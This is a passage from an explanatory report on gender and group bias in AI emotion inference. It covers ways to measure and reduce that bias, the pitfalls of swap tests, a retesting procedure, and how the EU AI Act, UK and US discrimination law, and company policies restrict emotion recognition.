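A system can report the probabilities of several emotions instead of naming only the most likely one. A small shift in probability, which could otherwise switch a robot from a smile to a sad face, would then change the output only slightly. This helps only if the rest of the product uses the probabilities. The probabilities should also be equally reliable for each group. For example, among people given a 40 per cent probability of anger, about 40 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women should say they are angry.

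Withholding uncertain labels can also reduce differences, but the effect depends on the threshold. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, pressed lips meant a 60 per cent probability of anger for a man and a 67 per cent probability of sadness for a woman. If the system gives a label only when its probability is at least 70 per cent, it gives none in either case, so the gender difference for this face disappears. However, 475 of the 2,000 people then get no label.

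With a threshold of 65 per cent, the system would not label the men but would still label all 225 women with pressed lips as sad, including the 75 who are angry.

### Asking the user and accepting corrections

A product can replace its guess with a question, such as "How are you feeling about this?" In the customer service example, the 128 men wrongly flagged as angry would get a question instead of a message about their anger. But if the assistant asked only the people it flagged, it would question 261 of every 1,000 men and 86 of every 1,000 women. Asking everyone would avoid this difference, though some users would find the question intrusive or have reason to hide their anger.

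Some participants in *SENSE-7* saw follow-up questions as a form of empathy, but this finding does not show whether such questions work equally well for different groups.

Showing users the emotion a system has inferred lets them correct it, but seeing it can influence their answer, as the descriptions did in *On Being Told How We Feel*. Asking users how they feel before showing them the inferred emotion would be better.

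Developers should not treat a user's silence about an emotion label as agreement, since the user may not notice the label or bother to correct it. A correction should also update any stored notes, or the assistant could act on the same wrong guess months later.

### How a remedy can mislead

The fine-tuned models in Herbert and colleagues' workshop paper showed no significant gender differences, but they assigned about 21 of the 26 possible labels to the average caption and never used "anger". Assigning nearly every emotion to everyone leaves little room for differences between men and women, and a model that never uses "anger" cannot attribute it more often to men.

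Removing identity cues can also stop a system from detecting an emotion at all. In the pressed-lips example, a system that ignores gender labels everyone sad and so misses all 225 angry people.

A model can also pass a test for group differences by applying one group's norm to everyone. In the preprint, Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both the same 1,000 captions with gender removed. The copy trained on captions about women used "suffering" 79 times and "disquietment" 76 times, while the other used "suffering" 20 times and "disquietment" 188 times. By this report's calculation, ten of the 26 differences between the copies remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

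Either copy might pass a swap test by giving the same answer for Daniel and Anna, yet still follow a pattern learned from only one gender. Some of the difference may come from which photographs were in each small sample, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

A swap test cannot detect these problems. Suppose 100 men and 100 women write messages, and 20 in each group say they are angry. The angry men write bluntly, but many of the angry women write indirectly. The tester then changes the name on each message.

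| | Never names anger | Recognises only blunt anger | Recognises both styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that change with the name | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Angry men detected | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Angry women detected | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 0 of 160 | 16 of 160 | 14 of 160 |

The third model has the worst result on the swap test but is the only one that works well for both groups.

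### Retesting after a change

The following procedure would catch both problems.

1. Before applying the remedy, set aside test cases with self-reports from people in each group. Include many cases of the emotions that concern you, and confirm that the untreated model shows a difference.
2. Run matched pairs through the untreated and treated models. Count the pairs in which the answer changes, and run identical inputs twice to see how often it changes anyway.
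3. Compare how often each model uses each emotion and how many emotions it names per case. This would expose a model that has stopped naming anger or now names almost everything.
4. Calculate precision, recall and false-alarm rates for each group, using that group's own self-reports. This would expose a model that follows one group's norm. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a similar check in *EMO-Debias* (2025), a comparison of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, which considers overall accuracy together with gender gaps in correct detections and false alarms.
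5. Test events whose meaning depends on identity, and check that the model still recognises the differences people report.
6. Repeat the comparison with free-text replies, and count refusals separately for each group.

If recall falls substantially for any group, the remedy has failed that group, even if the gap between groups has narrowed.

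## Deciding whether the inference should be made at all

After testing, the organisation using the system (the "deployer" in EU law) has to decide what to do with the system's inferences. It could leave the inference out, show it only to the person concerned, use it to prompt a question, or let the system act on it.

Precision helps with this choice. Suppose that acting on a correct guess does B units of good and acting on a wrong one does C units of harm. If the system's precision is q, acting does more good than harm on average when q × B is larger than (1 − q) × C, which is the same as

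q > C / (B + C)

If a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, precision has to be above 67 per cent for the guesses to do more good than harm overall. On the ISEAR events, Llama2-13b's precision for anger was 81 per cent for women and 51 per cent for men, so it would meet that threshold only for women. The deployer could let the assistant act only on its guesses about women, but would then be treating customers differently because of their gender.

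A better solution is an action that does less harm when the guess is wrong. If the assistant asks a question instead, and an unnecessary question does half as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, and the model's precision meets it for both men and women. But if only 1 per cent of customers are angry, precision would be about 6 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women, and even asking a question would do more harm than good.

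This calculation assumes that the deployer is free to choose. In some settings, EU law has already made the choice.

### What EU law counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

Biometric data comes from measuring a person's body or behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give faces, voices, gait, heartbeats and typing style as examples of sources. The data does not have to identify anyone, so this definition is broader than the one in the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law.

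The Commission also interprets "emotion" broadly, so a company can't escape the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude". But the Act excludes pain and fatigue, and it also excludes merely detecting a visible expression. For example, a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but an employer that infers a worker is unhappy from the lack of a smile is using emotion recognition.

These exclusions apply regardless of evidence of bias. The drowsiness detectors that worked much worse for some ethnic groups than others fall outside the definition because fatigue is not an emotion. Software that only labels smiles also falls outside it, even if it misses most men's smiles.

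### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In recital 44, part of the Act's introductory text, lawmakers doubted the science behind emotion recognition and warned that it could lead to discrimination and intrude on privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. They were especially concerned about workers and students, who have less power than the organisations that would monitor them. The ban applies even if a developer shows that its software is equally accurate for every group.

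The Commission's guidelines extend the workplace ban to job applicants, contractors, volunteers and people on video calls. The ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger, but not its customers'. In education, whether the ban applies can depend on who chose the software. A school may not require its students to use a language-learning app that reads emotions, but a person may choose to use one. The guidelines also allow some training uses, such as role-play for actors, if the results cannot affect anyone's assessment.

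The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Monitoring staff for burnout, depression or general stress does not qualify. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer might therefore monitor anxiety in someone operating a dangerous machine, but could not use the results to judge their performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

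The medical uses that the Commission accepts include helping autistic employees, for example to understand their colleagues' emotions. This could be valuable, but the software would be analysing the colleagues' faces. If one of them had facial palsy, it might label their smile as unhappy.

### Duties in other settings

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. The rules start at different times, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed some of them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

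| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

As of December 2026, a shop that uses AI to read emotions in its customers' faces must tell them, but the high-risk duties will not apply for another year. Those duties include managing risks, checking data for bias and arranging human oversight. The EU is producing technical standards to help companies comply. By October 2026, it had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, so companies do not yet have an agreed limit on how much a system's results can differ between groups.

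The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. The notice must be clear and accessible to disabled people. It can be a sign, an icon, a spoken message or a pop-up, such as one telling players before a game starts that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. Police are exempt where the law permits them to use such systems to detect, prevent or investigate crime.

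The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the deployer uses the system, although data protection law may. The European Commission points out that giving notice does not make an unlawful use lawful. A notice is also a weak safeguard against bias, because a customer who reads it will not learn whether the software often misreads people like them.

Testing for bias can require sensitive data. The Act bans systems that infer individual people's race from biometric data, though it allows companies to label lawfully acquired datasets. A deployer comparing error rates by race should therefore not have its cameras guess visitors' race, but it could recruit volunteers who state their own race and any disability. The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

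### Three cases

The table applies the Commission's interpretation to three kinds of system, two of which can work in different ways.

| System and evidence | Used on workers or students | Used on customers or patients |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot that reads faces | Banned, with exceptions | High-risk |
| Voice assistant that analyses tone | Banned, with exceptions | High-risk |
| Voice assistant that analyses only a transcript | Apparently outside the ban | Apparently not emotion recognition |
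| Chatbot that analyses typed words | Apparently outside the ban | Apparently not emotion recognition |
| Chatbot that also analyses typing rhythm | Banned, with exceptions | High-risk |

In its guidelines, the Commission specifically places care robots outside the ban. But a care home is also a workplace, and a robot that reads residents' faces will sometimes capture nurses' faces too. The Commission accepts that deployers can't avoid this completely, but it requires safeguards and makes deployers responsible for ensuring that staff are not harmed.

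The law therefore permits the robot, but that doesn't mean its guesses are good enough. Suppose a resident with Parkinson's disease is enjoying music, and the robot interprets her still face as sadness. Turning the music off would take away something she likes, whereas asking whether she wants to continue would let her correct the mistake. If a resident can't answer, the robot could alert a carer who knows her instead of acting alone.

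A voice assistant that infers frustration from a customer's tone uses biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the similar example of a call centre that analyses customers' voices to decide when to transfer an angry caller to a human employee. The company would also have to avoid analysing the employee's voice for emotion during the call.

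The definition is harder to apply to assistants that process sound directly and never produce an emotion label. The purpose is clear if a company advertises that its assistant detects frustration, but less clear if the assistant has learned to reply differently to tense voices. The effect on the caller may be the same in both cases. Companies could often avoid the problem by having the assistant offer human help after two failed requests, whatever the caller sounds like.

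A chatbot that guesses sadness from typed words may fall outside all the rules on emotion recognition. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions without biometric data. Their example is software that analyses the tone of an article. A chatbot assessing its user is more personal, but the general statement covers both. According to the 2026 draft, the Act also does not specifically class language-based AI companions as high-risk, although a companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls could be.

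This interpretation is open to challenge. The text of the ban refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the biometric data requirement from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, partly to keep the rules consistent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary, also describes the scope of the ban as "not entirely straightforward".

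If the Commission is right, the law bans employers from using software that infers employees' moods from their voices in a video meeting, but not software that infers them from the transcript. A transcript can still reveal an employee's dialect or gender, and the emotions that text models inferred varied with both.

Other parts of the Act can still apply to text. They include high-risk rules for AI used in recruitment and in managing workers, and bans on some kinds of harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users would not learn from that notice that the chatbot was estimating their mood.

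### Discrimination law in the UK and the US

Discrimination law can cover these cases because it depends on how an organisation treats people, whatever data its software uses. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 applies to employers and businesses that serve the public. It prohibits direct discrimination, such as treating someone worse because she is Black. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule. Employers and service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. For a job applicant with facial palsy, an adjustment could be an interview without facial analysis.

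US federal law is more divided. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race and sex discrimination in employment, including some seemingly neutral practices that have unequal effects. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations and applies to businesses open to the public. But the Civil Rights Act's rules for places such as hotels and restaurants cover race but not sex. If a hotel's AI assistant ended conversations with men more often because it wrongly labelled them angry, those men might have to rely on state law, such as California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers sex discrimination by businesses.

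These laws are hard to use without test results. A customer sees only the reply she received and can't tell whether a man who wrote the same message would have received a better one. A matched-pair test could show that the system treats women and men differently, but not why it gave her that reply.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also warned against emotion analysis, out of concern that wrong inferences would lead to discrimination. In *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), Deputy Commissioner Stephen Bonner said of biometric and emotion AI products, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The ICO told organisations to assess the risks before using emotion analysis, and says in *Biometrics technologies* that it will investigate those that fail to meet its expectations. Unlike the EU's ban, this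 approach lets organisations make the initial decision about whether to use emotion analysis.

### What companies have ruled out

A supplier can also restrict what a deployer does. According to How's *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*, Microsoft stopped offering new customers emotion inference in its Azure Face service in June 2022, and existing customers were due to lose it on 30 June 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives several reasons, including privacy and a lack of consensus on the definition of emotions. The company also removed the service's estimates of gender, age and smiles.

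*Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, a response by researchers who study emotional AI, points out that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face. For its other emotion systems, Microsoft promised only careful analysis. Even without a product that outputs emotion labels, a developer can still ask a general-purpose multimodal model how someone in a photograph feels.

Developers of such models can restrict emotion inference through their terms of use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited inferring people's emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons, much like the EU's ban. They can also train a model to refuse. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a report on its risks and safeguards, describes training the model not to guess traits such as race or intelligence from a speaker's voice.

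Neither measure removes the differences that tests look for. Terms of use work only if customers follow them, and a model that refuses to state a speaker's race may still respond differently based on it.

### Ban, limit or test

A general ban on inferring emotions from faces and voices would remove the need to decide which settings are dangerous. The imbalance of power that lawmakers saw in the workplace also exists when a police officer stops someone or a care home monitors a resident. Yet the Commission's 2026 draft lists police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as high-risk rather than banned, although a false alarm from one could do far more harm than a false alarm in an office. Better accuracy would not resolve every objection, since a system can identify anger correctly and still help a company dismiss the complaint behind it.

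But a general ban would also stop people from using such tools for themselves. A blind person might want to know whether the person across the table is smiling or looks upset, and could treat the answer as a hint. Banning inference from text would be even harder. A chatbot that replies gently to someone who writes "my brother died this morning" has in some sense inferred sadness, and a law against this would make its replies worse.

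The EU limits emotion recognition according to where it is used. This protects workers and students without waiting for researchers to measure every system, and an employer can usually tell whether the ban applies. But the boundaries don't always match the risks. The same voice software can be illegal when used on a call-centre employee and legal when used on the customer, although a wrong label could cost the customer a refund.

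Allowing only systems that pass a test would keep useful products in use and exclude poor ones, based on each system's own errors. However, a test needs correct answers to compare against, and for many groups researchers have not collected the necessary reports from people about what they felt. A pass would also apply only to the conditions tested. Precision can fall sharply when software moves from a complaints line to general enquiries, and an updated model may behave differently from the one that passed.

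Testing is more convincing as an addition to limits on where emotion inference may be used than as a replacement for them. When people cannot refuse or challenge an inference, and a mistake could lose them a job or make a police officer suspect them, the case for a ban is strong even if average accuracy is good. If people can refuse without penalty, whoever deploys the system should still have to show that it works for each group it will be used on, and that asking people how they feel would not serve the same purpose.
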